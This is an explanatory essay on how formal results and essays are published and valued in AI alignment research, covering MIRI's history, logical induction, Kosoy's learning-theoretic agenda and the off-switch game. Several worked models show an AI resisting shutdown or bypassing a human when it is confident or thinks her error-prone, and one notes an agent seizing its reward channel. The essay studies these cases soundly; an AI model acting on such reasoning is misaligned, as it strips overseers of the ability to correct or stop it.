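# Formal theorems and informal essays in AI safety research: what gets written, published and cited

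## What are formal results and essays in AI safety research?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. It is a branch of AI safety, the wider effort to keep AI systems from causing harm. *The Alignment Project*, an account by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of its grant programme for alignment research, describes the aim as powerful AI systems that reliably act as intended.

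Much AI safety research concerns systems that nobody has built yet. AISI calls today's methods of training and controlling AI "likely insufficient for the systems of tomorrow", and points to early signs of trouble in small-scale experiments. Researchers test existing models, but they need an argument to apply the results to a more capable future system, perhaps built by other methods. Engineers in most fields deal with this problem by letting a design fail and then fixing it. For some of the failures that worry alignment researchers, such as a system that behaves well until nobody can correct it any more, the data would come only from the accident itself. Because data alone can't settle the field's questions, researchers also use mathematics and plain argument. AISI lists its priority research areas roughly in order from the most theoretical to the most empirical.

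### Formal results, essays and experiments

A formal result is a statement proved from explicit definitions and assumptions. It may be a theorem, a bound on some quantity, or a counterexample to a general claim. An essay, whether on a blog or in a philosophy journal, argues in ordinary language without proofs or experiments. In an experiment, researchers run a system under stated conditions and report what happened.

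An essayist can argue briefly, for example, that an AI system might resist being switched off, because a system with almost any goal does worse at that goal once it is off and so has a reason to stay on. Readers test the claim by looking for exceptions.

A mathematician would start by replacing the words with definitions, which is called formalisation. Suppose an agent collects one unit of reward at every step while it runs and nothing after shutdown, and values each later step at a fraction γ of the step before, with γ between 0 and 1. If it accepts shutdown after the present step, its total is 1. If it gives up c units of reward once to block the shutdown and then runs forever, its total is 1 + γ + γ² + … − c, which equals 1/(1 − γ) − c. An agent that picks the larger total therefore blocks the shutdown exactly when c is less than γ/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, it blocks the shutdown whenever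 doing so means giving up less than 9 units of reward.

That is a tiny formal result, and nobody who accepts the definitions can reject it. A critic can still deny that a real AI system resembles an agent that adds up discounted rewards and picks the larger sum. That resemblance is a modelling assumption, meaning a premise that links the mathematical objects to real systems and that the proof cannot establish.

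An experimenter would instead give an existing model a task, tell it that a shutdown is coming, and count how often it interferes. Such work has become elaborate. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), five AI agents work in parallel to repair the same alignment failure in a target model. Each agent proposes a method, trains the model within a fixed computing budget and sends it to a separate evaluator, which keeps the held-out test data out of the agents' reach. The scores appear on a shared leaderboard, and the run continues for up to 48 hours or until performance stops improving. Isolating the test data guards against methods tuned to the test, but not against the possibility that the next generation of models will fail differently.

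Many works mix these forms. The Alignment Journal, a new venue for alignment research, has published reviewers' accounts of three papers from ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, and all three are hybrids. One of them, by Abram Demski, takes up a question from informal writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested judging a theory of decision-making by whether an agent that uses the theory would choose to keep it. Wei Dai had answered with updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows, roughly, the plan it would have picked before it observed anything. Demski mathematically defines a "fair" decision problem as one that penalises an agent only for its pattern of decisions. He then proves that, in certain fair problems, an updateless agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. A second theorem shows that, under further conditions, this trust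 is self-fulfilling, so the agent is right to have it. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, described the paper's contribution as "conceptual clarification through formalization rather than surprising theorems".

The other two papers combine formal and informal work in different proportions. The first proves conditions under which very wide, randomly initialised neural networks behave like random functions. An anonymous reviewer considered the proof a fairly straightforward extension of known results. The paper then uses the proof to propose a conjecture about how far people can hope to explain what goes on inside a network, and argues in prose that the conjecture matters. The second paper models a predictor that must divide its limited capacity between circuits for single tasks and circuits that help with every task. The paper derives an approximately optimal division with algebra and checks it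 by computation. Rif Saurous, who reviewed it, pointed out that nothing in the model learns and that it is unclear which parameter values are reasonable.

### Rigour, formality and peer review

Rigour, formality and peer review are distinct, though people often talk about them as if they came together. A piece of work is rigorous when its assumptions and steps are explicit and sound enough to withstand a competent reader's search for errors. It is formal to the extent that it states its argument in mathematical definitions and symbols. It is peer reviewed when other researchers examine it before a venue accepts it.

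A September 2022 exchange on LessWrong, a public discussion site, helps to distinguish rigour from formality. It appeared under a follow-up to *AI x-risk reduction*, a post about choosing academia over industry. One commenter counted two things as rigour, "formal definitions and proofs" or experiments that are well described, executed and interpreted. By that definition, a careful experiment can be fully rigorous without a theorem. The commenter also doubted that anyone could get very clear about many alignment questions without one or the other, and gave arguments about "optimization" as an example because they depend so much on the details of definitions and experiments. Another participant objected that plenty of good books in other fields are clear and well argued without formal definitions, proofs or experiments. The objection is right in general, as work by historians and lawyers shows.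 It is a weaker reply to the narrower complaint that alignment writers use terms such as "rational agent" without stating the assumptions behind them.

Even mathematicians don't equate rigour with formality. They publish proofs written mostly in prose with symbols, not in a formal language that a computer could check step by step. William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that the shared standards of working mathematicians are much more reliable than formal documents. He wrote that people are poor at checking formal correctness but quite good at spotting the weak point in an argument. Philosophers disagree about how the two kinds of proof are related. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) uses the name "Standard View" for the position that the rigour of an ordinary proof depends on the existence of a formal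 version. Critics answer that a single ordinary proof usually has many formal versions, which makes the formal versions look like commentaries on the original. A defender of the view thinks this fact supports it, because it helps to explain how an informal proof can reliably convince us that some formal proof exists.

Peer review doesn't distinguish formal results from essays, since researchers can post a sound proof on a forum without review and a journal can referee an essay that contains no mathematics.

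### Where the work appears and who checks it

Most technical papers in the field first reach readers through arXiv, a free online repository where authors post manuscripts before, or instead of, formal publication. Volunteer moderators with expertise in the subject quickly check that a submission is in the right subject area and would interest professional researchers, as arXiv explains in *Volunteer Moderators*. They do not referee submissions, and any that look acceptable are posted without further action from them. In computer science, review articles and position papers (papers that argue for a view or a research direction) now need outside peer review first, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

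In machine learning, conferences carry more weight than journals. Authors submit to a deadline, and the organisers draw at least some of the reviewers from the people who have submitted papers. The founders of the Alignment Journal describe these reviewers as "restricted, rushed, and weakly motivated". They are promoting an alternative, so their judgement should be discounted somewhat, but the conferences do review papers in yearly batches with a limited pool of reviewers. NeurIPS (2026), one of the most prominent of these conferences, asks authors submitting to its main track to choose a contribution type, one of which is "Theory". It asks reviewers of theory papers to examine the core arguments closely enough to be highly confident in the results, but does not expect them to verify every line of a proof.

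Learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data and with what resources, has its own smaller conferences. COLT's *Call for Papers* for 2027 requires authors to submit every proof needed to support their results, in an appendix if necessary. Reviewers and authors do not know each other's names, and authors can answer the reviews before the final decision. The main text may run to 12 pages, and reviewers judge novelty and significance primarily on those pages. The *Submission instructions* for ALT, another learning-theory conference, also require all proofs but warn that reviewers may not read past page 12. Peer review of a theorem therefore means that experts found the argument convincing, but not always that any of them worked through the whole proof.

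Workshops are smaller meetings, often attached to a conference, where researchers present work in progress. NeurIPS notes that ideas in workshop submissions may be only partly supported. Workshops have loose standards for accepting papers, and a workshop paper usually does not count as a formal publication, so its authors can revise it and submit it elsewhere.

Editors at traditional journals choose referees for their knowledge of the subject, and the exchange between referees and authors can take a long time. Journals in mathematics, philosophy or computer science can all publish work relevant to alignment, but the Alignment Journal's founders say these journals are often unfamiliar with the alignment literature and the problems behind it.

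LessWrong is a forum that anyone can read and where authors can publish without waiting for a referee. The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018, is a more selective site that shares its software and database. According to the Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a guide from about 2021, some 50 to 100 members can post there without review and can promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Submissions from everyone else go into a queue, and they appear on LessWrong in the meantime whatever the outcome. The Alignment Forum promises a decision within three days and at least a one-sentence explanation for a rejection. New members are rare, and an administrator quoted in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* wrote that the team is very unlikely to accept almost any application and prefers to invite people itself.

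So the Forum vets its members rather than each of their posts. Once a post is up, readers judge it by voting and commenting, which the Forum's guide calls "peer review" (the quotation marks are the guide's). Some posts get thorough criticism from experts this way, but many get very little. The site also supports LaTeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics, so people can post full proofs as easily as essays.

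### What a publication norm is

A publication norm is a shared expectation about what counts as a contribution. Reviewers and funders enforce it by rejecting papers and proposals. Readers and colleagues enforce it less openly, by choosing what to read, cite and praise. Some norms are written down in calls for submissions and reviewing guidelines, and newcomers learn the rest by watching what gets rewarded.

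Mathematicians have publicly disagreed about their field's emphasis on theorems. Thurston complained of a "strong communal emphasis on theorem-credits", meaning that credit goes chiefly to whoever proves the theorem. He thought this slowed progress by obscuring how much mathematics depends on teamwork. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn (1994), in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, agreed that he had found real weaknesses in how mathematicians teach and communicate, but they still defended proof because it produces techniques for other problems and clues to new phenomena.

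Alignment research has no single norm of this kind, because its researchers answer to several communities. COLT focuses primarily on theory and welcomes experiments as support. NeurIPS expects most submissions to fall under its "General" type, where theoretical analysis or experimental results can support a claim. The Alignment Forum welcomes any thought that a researcher would raise with a colleague in the lab. In the first round of its grant programme, AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and announced 60 grantees. It assessed applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and none of these criteria mentions proofs or experiments. The Alignment Journal will consider a theorem, but also a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong".

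A claim that "AI safety researchers prefer theorems" needs to specify which researchers, and to show how strong the preference is from what they accept, fund, read and cite. Written rules are only initial evidence, since reviewers can ignore them. A large number of theorems wouldn't settle the question either, because people who enjoy proving theorems will do so even without demand for them.

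## Where did the preference for mathematics come from?

Alignment researchers got their preference for theorems partly from academic theorists, who had always published them, and partly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI spent most of its early years on essays and public outreach, turned to mathematics in 2013, and had moved to policy work by 2024.

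### Ideal agents and ideal learners

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, which he named AIXI. At each step, the agent sends an action to its environment, which sends back an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every program that might be producing those replies and discards the ones that contradict what it has seen. It gives each remaining program a weight of 1/2^ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so a program three bits longer than another counts for an eighth as much. It then takes the action with the highest weighted average of future reward. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter assumes only that the environment comes from a computable distribution.

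Nobody can run AIXI, because it considers infinitely many programs and a computer can only approach the answer in the limit. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter described it as more a theory or definition than an algorithm. He still presented it as a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem (his quotation marks), and argued that no other agent can match or beat it in every environment. AIXI gave theorists of advanced AI an example to follow, in which they could define an ideal agent and prove things about it before working out how to build one.

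Statistical learning theorists study more modest learners, and they want guarantees that hold for any source of data. Suppose a learner must choose one of N rules, one of which is perfect, and picks any rule that fits every example so far. A rule with an error rate above ε fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that at least one such rule fits them all is therefore below N × e^(−εm). With 1,000 rules and an ε of 5%, 231 examples bring that chance under 1%.

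No experiment could establish this guarantee, since it covers sources of data that nobody has sampled. It holds only if the examples come from the same source as the cases on which the learner will later use the rule. Contributions to a field that asks such questions are normally theorems, which is why COLT requires full proofs. Vanessa Kosoy later built her learning-theoretic agenda for alignment on this tradition.

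### MIRI's reasons

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It dates its focus on alignment to about 2003, when its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave up his belief that greater intelligence brings greater morality. For much of the next decade it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and published Yudkowsky's long series of essays known as the Sequences. It produced little research on "Friendly AI", its name at the time for AI with humane values. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, listed that research from 2000 to 2012 as a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers.

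MIRI (2013) then announced that it would cut back outreach and concentrate on mathematics. It classed an open problem of Friendly AI as maths if someone knew how to state it crisply, and as philosophy if nobody yet did. It chose the maths problems because valuable philosophical research was difficult to buy and mathematical research won academic attention more easily. Work on AI strategy depended on several assumptions that other researchers might not share, whereas any mathematician with the right background could work on a clearly stated problem without thinking it socially important.

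These reasons concern hiring and reputation. Neither implies that people learn more about AI from a theorem than from a good essay. The mathematics did attract attention, however. Muehlhauser told supporters in *Greetings from The Executive Director* that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft of MIRI's first mathematical result within hours of its appearance.

That result came out of a week-long workshop with four participants in November 2012. It concerned an AI that rewrites its own code, but only after proving that the new version is safe. To approve a successor that works in the same way, the AI has to rely on proofs that the successor has not yet produced. Löb's theorem is an obstacle because it implies that a consistent proof system of the usual strength cannot prove, as a general principle, that whatever it proves is true. The participants used probabilities in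 place of certainty to find a kind of loophole in a related theorem by Alfred Tarski, on whether a language can define its own truth. They hoped this loophole would lead to a way round Löb's theorem too.

In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky called a meeting where he, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, all sceptical of MIRI's strategy, questioned Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky about it. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser thought that technical problems attracted cleverer people than strategy did, and he wanted those people to work on strategy too. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He also suspected Yudkowsky of wanting a theorem-prover where a statistical test would do.

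Yudkowsky's answer is the best argument in the transcript for doing theory. He was happy to bet on the next draw from a barrel after a thousand good draws from it. But a superintelligent system, he argued, would operate in conditions that no test had sampled, and it might have altered its own code. A learning theorist would recognise the complaint, since a statistical guarantee can fail when new cases don't come from the same source as the tested ones. A proof wouldn't necessarily succeed where the test fails, because it also depends on assumptions about the new conditions. Muehlhauser conceded that even for a Mars probe, engineers prove only some properties, and they also test some parts statistically and build in spare hardware.

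Muehlhauser gave a more general account in MIRI's 2013 essay *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*. Philosophers argued for centuries about how people can learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that causes can sometimes be inferred from data without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does this in seconds. Muehlhauser expected the problems of Friendly AI to go through the same stages. He also warned that people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics than at turning mathematics into machines, because they leave things out. His example was Solomonoff induction, the method of weighting programs by length that AIXI uses. Some very sophisticated thinkers had said it solved the problem of inductive inference, but for subtle reasons it doesn't quite solve it.

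The following year, the research agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) turned this outlook into a list of problems. It began with an experiment in which researchers used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, to evolve an oscillator. The resulting design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the seemingly relevant features of the board would never have revealed that solution. Soares and Fallenstein argued that when a system is cleverer than its designers, extensive testing plus a gut feeling is not enough, and people also need a formal understanding of why it should behave well.

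They meant knowing precisely what problem the system is supposed to solve and why this particular system solves it. The second part had to wait for real systems, but they thought theorists could start on the first. They compared this work with computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but the description shows what a practical chess program is approximating.

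Hutter's work came closest to such a description for intelligence in general, and Soares and Fallenstein took a measure of intelligence derived from AIXI as the type of formalisation they wanted. They also listed its omissions. AIXI sits outside its environment and exchanges messages with it, while a real AI runs on hardware inside the world. Because AIXI's reward arrives through its observations, an agent that scored well on the measure might seize control of that channel instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Many of the agenda's problems come from trying to repair these omissions.

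The agenda selected problems that were concrete enough to allow immediate progress, that few others were working on, and that researchers could not safely leave to future AI systems. The first criterion favours questions that are already close to mathematics, whether or not they matter most.

### Workshops, a forum and logical induction

MIRI held five workshops in 2013 for 35 different researchers. Fifteen of them had doctorates, nine in mathematics and four in computer science, and only three held faculty posts. Muehlhauser had the impression that MIRI published about as much progress that year as in all its previous years combined. When he talked to leading researchers, perhaps the most common complaint was that the work was either not formal enough, which more mathematics would fix, or too unclear to follow without more effort than they would spend.

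He had also begun to see a drawback in problems that people could work on without caring about AI. Outsiders who treated them as ordinary mathematics could spend all day on work that was very close to AI safety but had no discernible value for it. The workshops introduced the programme to many people but led to less independent research than he had hoped.

In March 2015 MIRI opened a website for discussing the agenda's problems. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) lists early posts including "An implementation of modal UDT", on a version of updateless decision theory, and one by Paul Christiano that presents stable self-improvement as a research problem. MIRI's researchers and their collaborators could now share technical work with specialists without going through a journal.

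MIRI's best-known theorem, from 2016, concerns uncertainty about mathematics itself. Probability theory works well for a coin toss, but it doesn't account for a reasoner who hasn't finished thinking. If one statement implies another, the laws of probability make the second at least as likely as the first. If the 87,653rd digit of π is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as of the sum before calculating anything. Actual reasoners need a way to assign sensible odds to the digit before they finish calculating it.

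*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 60% is a price of 60 cents. If the market priced a sentence and its opposite at 60 cents each, a trader could sell one share of both for $1.20 and pay out exactly $1, whichever was true. If it priced "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for every large n, a trader could keep selling and make about 20 cents per share on average. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices do not allow unlimited profits to any trading strategy that a computer can calculate reasonably fast (in polynomial time) and that risks only a limited sum.

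The paper proves that a computable algorithm meets this standard, and that many desirable properties follow from meeting it. The algorithm's beliefs become logically consistent in the limit. It picks up patterns among mathematical facts long before it could check the facts one by one, and settles on about 10% for the digit of π if no quick method of predicting the digits exists. It also learns what its own beliefs are, without running into the usual paradoxes of self-reference. The proofs continue past page 120. The paper calls the result "ultimately impractical" as a piece of engineering, because the algorithm wastes resources and its guarantees hold only eventually, with poor limits on how long that takes.

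### What a funder made of it

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, examined this research in 2016 before deciding how much money to give MIRI. MIRI submitted five results it considered particularly noteworthy, including an early version of logical induction and an unpublished draft by Kosoy. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah) reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. Logical induction existed only as a presentation, which MIRI wanted to keep confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the whole agenda.

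Most of the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on software for checking proofs, the only one of the five published in conference proceedings. Its reviewer thought that relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the total output with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally did not think solving the agenda's problems was crucial, and they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

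MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If that is right, the low marks are weak evidence about the progress and better evidence that MIRI still needed to explain its work, even with proofs.

Open Philanthropy still gave $500,000, though it decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year. It thought its own assessment might be wrong, and it wanted more people and a wider range of approaches in the field. It also wanted to reward MIRI for publicising and clarifying the problem of aligning AI with human values as early as 2001, when very few others paid it much attention. MIRI had done this largely through its non-technical writing, not the mathematics about which the funder had strong reservations.

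A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the increase largely to one very positive review of MIRI's logical induction theorem, by a machine-learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's work. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so a large one no longer risked looking like a special endorsement. After hearing from its advisers, it was still sceptical on balance, and it claimed only that the research had a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable.

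### From theorems to "deconfusion"

MIRI had started to diversify its research before that review arrived. It assigned half its team to a programme on advanced systems inspired by neural networks (MIRI, 2016), and later described 2017 as a transitional year in which it took on projects that relied much more on programming.

The larger change came in November 2018, when Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, announced that most of MIRI's new results would stay private unless someone specifically decided to release them. He feared that insights into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and he reported that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about this. Writing for outsiders also took time, and few outsiders had any use for the results. He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, get criticism and raise money.

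Soares also explained that he had valued logical induction for the conceptual progress it represented rather than for any particular theorem. A few years earlier, nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and now somebody could. He called this "deconfusion", which roughly means becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. He complained that no AI venue would take a paper whose message was that its authors used to be confused about something and were now slightly less so. He apologised that the papers he had written for academic publication did a bad job of explaining the original confusion. By his account, academic norms had led him to present the result and leave out the part he cared about.

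Private research doesn't seem to have put Open Philanthropy off, so it was not funding MIRI for a steady supply of published theorems. In 2019 it added $2.65 million over two years and saw the case for and against much as before. In 2020 it recommended a further $7.7 million, its largest grant to MIRI up to then.

Also in 2018, the Alignment Forum replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum as the online home of the research. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, Arnold wrote that the old site was difficult to maintain and hard for newcomers to join. He added that agent foundations was one paradigm and that the scope should be wider. The founders said that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or journal, but they chose a website because they expected much faster and more comprehensive criticism.

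They also asked people invited to the test version how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 to 5, and received 34 replies. Theoretical research of the sort MIRI did averaged 4.4, machine-learning research 4.2, and good informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions 4.1. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that these researchers preferred theory to essays only slightly, if at all. According to the site's *Welcome & FAQ!*, several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts by the time the Forum was nearly three years old.

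"Embedded Agency", by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, was one of the series that opened the Forum. It explains in ordinary language the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. Unlike AIXI, such an agent is smaller than its environment and has no sharp boundary with it. It has to reason about itself, and its parts may work against each other. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced the series alongside the new policy on secrecy. That same month MIRI edited an older page, *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), to recommend "Embedded Agency" as the full introduction to its research problems. This informal exposition became a standard way into the mathematical programme.

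In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein could reasonably say that most of the work of aligning smarter-than-human systems was nearly impossible to start without working designs. Researchers can now use language models to test whether a suspected failure occurs and whether a proposed remedy helps, although these models are not designs for smarter-than-human systems. The successes of deep learning also made advanced AI look much more likely to arrive by the route on which Open Philanthropy's advisers had expected agent foundations to be least useful.

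MIRI (2024) turned to policy and public outreach because it thought technical research was very unlikely to solve alignment in time. One reader welcomed the change but wondered whether staff recruited largely for their technical knowledge could make the switch.

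## What does a theorem add to an argument?

MIRI turned to policy because it doubted that technical research could solve alignment in time. Vanessa Kosoy, whose work MIRI had funded, carried on with mathematics. In an interview with Will Petillo, she said that regulation could at best buy time, and that people would still need a theory to make use of that time. She thought AI that could threaten humanity was probably still decades away, a longer estimate than many of her colleagues gave. A slow research programme looks more worthwhile if there is that much time.

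### Kosoy's case for theory

Kosoy gave her reasons in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a long post restating a case she first made in 2018 and still mostly agreed with. She wants a general mathematical theory of agents, by which she means systems that build models of the world and use them to plan towards goals.

Suppose an informal argument that an AI design is safe has ten steps. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. The argument may also depend on something that nobody has noticed. If a mathematician can turn it into a proof, other people can check the steps, and they only have to worry about the assumptions, which are now written down. Kosoy considers this a much better position, although she doesn't claim that it brings certainty. Ten independent assumptions at 95% each also have about a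 60% chance of all being true, but people now know which ten to investigate.

Kosoy hopes alignment can follow the model of cryptography, with proofs that a design is safe or at least precise conjectures with strong evidence behind them. A cryptographer typically proves that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem believed to be hard, such as quickly finding the factors of enormous numbers. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but people trust the assumption because capable mathematicians have tried for decades to find a fast method for ordinary computers and failed.

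Kosoy also points out the limits of the comparison with cryptography. A provably secure protocol doesn't protect a user who chooses a birthday as a password, because an attacker can try all 366 dates. The proof is still correct, but it applies only if the password is hard to guess. Similarly, people would have to check meticulously that an actual AI system met the assumptions of a safety proof, and she expects this to require physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. This is harder than her example suggests. Cryptographers mostly agree on what it means to break a code, and attackers test their assumptions every day. Alignment researchers have no agreed definition of an aligned system, and some of their assumptions would be about human values.

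Kosoy doesn't think experiments can replace theory. Like Yudkowsky in 2013, she worries about conditions that no test has covered, and AISI's *Learning Theory* gives a similar reason for studying how models learn. In the interview, Kosoy warned about phase transitions, where behaviour changes abruptly at a point that couldn't be predicted from the earlier trend. Someone who measured water only as it cooled from 80°C to 10°C would see a steady drop in temperature and no sign that it would later freeze.

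Petillo suggested climate change as a case where people predict disasters that haven't happened yet. Kosoy liked the comparison because climate scientists know the physics of how carbon dioxide warms the planet, so they can forecast conditions that nobody has measured, though with wide margins of error. If they had only a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature, she said, people could argue about it forever. She thinks AI researchers are in that position. She hoped a theory would either give much stronger reasons to fear advanced AI or show that everyone could relax.

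It doesn't follow that theorists can supply such a theory. Kosoy is optimistic because algorithms are mathematical objects, which people can study without collecting data. But a neural network is also an algorithm, and she acknowledges that nobody has a good mathematical account of why deep learning works. Until somebody does, a theorem that leaves out whatever makes real networks succeed may be no better than a trend line as a guide to future systems. Kosoy wants experimenters and theorists to work together, and she argues for more theory mainly because she thinks it has fallen behind.

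Kosoy's other argument is that formal concepts help people reason even when nobody proves anything about a real system. Engineers who know what "heat", "temperature" and "entropy" mean can reason better about an engine even when they calculate nothing. Likewise, the designers of deep Q-learning, a method for training neural networks by reward, worked by analogy with a simpler method that mathematicians understood. Kosoy had a similar experience. She didn't take seriously the idea that a very capable AI might care nothing for people until she could write its values as a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number) and the AI as something that maximises it. In hindsight the idea seemed obvious to her. The definitions had helped her, so this is a benefit of formalisation and not specifically of theorems.

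In his introduction to the interview, Petillo wrote that anyone can join an argument about whether AI systems will seek power, but the terms are so imprecise that disagreements become "a clash of intuitions". Kosoy likewise said that disputes over whether a design is safe come down to hand-waving. A small mathematical literature has since developed on one such dispute, about whether an AI would let people switch it off.

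### The off-switch game

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that an AI could have a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He was answering people who had argued that it would not. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, presents a simple model of the problem.

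A robot is considering an action that affects a human. It wants whatever is best for her, but it isn't sure how good the action is. It can act at once without asking her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If she knows whether the action is good and always chooses correctly, deferring to her is worth 10 when it is good and 0 when it is bad, or 9 on average. By deferring, the robot avoids the average loss of 2 from the bad case.

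This works only because her decision depends on what she knows. If she allowed nine proposals in ten at random, deferring would be worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, and the robot would do better to act. A random shutdown gives the robot no information about whether its plan was good.

The theorem covers every belief the robot might have. It assumes that the human allows the action exactly when U, the action's value to her, is at least 0. Under that assumption, by the robot's own estimate, deferring is never worse than acting or switching off. If the robot thinks that U might be positive and might be negative, deferring is strictly better than either.

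The proof takes a few lines. When the human chooses correctly, deferring yields U if U is positive and 0 otherwise. That is never less than U, which the robot would get by acting, or 0, which it would get by switching off, so the average value of deferring can't be lower than that of either alternative. If U could be positive or negative, deferring beats acting when U is negative and beats switching off when U is positive, so its average is strictly higher than both.

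Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give the reasoning in words. If the human doesn't press the switch, the action must be good for her, and if she does press it, being stopped is better for the robot too. Most readers would find that convincing without a proof. The formal notation is more useful when one of the theorem's conditions fails.

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring gains 10 only when the action is good and she allows it, and loses 20 when the action is bad and she allows it by mistake. Its expected value is 0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e, or 9 − 11e. This is less than 7, the value of acting without asking her, when e is greater than 2/11, so a robot that thinks she errs more than about 18% of the time will bypass her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017)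 gives a general method that allows any beliefs about U and different error rates for good and bad actions.

The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the human must be for it to defer to her. With the same stakes, a robot that is 99% sure the action is good defers only if she errs less than about 2% of the time. At 99.9% the limit is about 0.2%, and at complete certainty any chance of a mistake makes the robot bypass her. Both sides of the original dispute were therefore right under some conditions. A robot that is certain of its goal has a reason to disable the switch unless the human is infallible, and an unsure robot has a reason to keep it if she is reliable enough.

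Deferring isn't always desirable either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to offer her a big red off switch.

A designer might try to make a robot more obedient by making it less confident than the evidence warrants. Suppose the action is good 90% of the time but the designer sets the robot's belief to 50%. The robot expects to lose 5 by acting, so it will defer to a human who errs 30% of the time. Deferring is actually worth 5.7, while acting is worth 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in their simulations, and it got worse as the robot had more actions to choose from.

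### Attacks on the assumptions

Russell has presented the result as a step towards "provably beneficial AI". The result is easily shortened to "a robot that is unsure what people want will let them switch it off", but this leaves out conditions, and much of the later work consists of finding and changing them.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant, Rob, who may book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if Rob can rely on her answer. But her answer could mislead him if he mishears it, or if she is lying or deceiving herself. If the chance of a misleading answer is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking.

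Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their theorem to a well-known result that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Neth shows that the comparison fails when answers can mislead, because deferring means obeying the answer as well as hearing it. Suppose 2% of answers are misleading. Rob was so confident beforehand that the hotel would suit Alice that, if she says no, her answer is fairly likely to be a mistake. Even after a no, Rob therefore expects the hotel to be worth about 2.8 to her. Rob loses nothing by listening to Alice, but will book the hotel whether she says yes or no.

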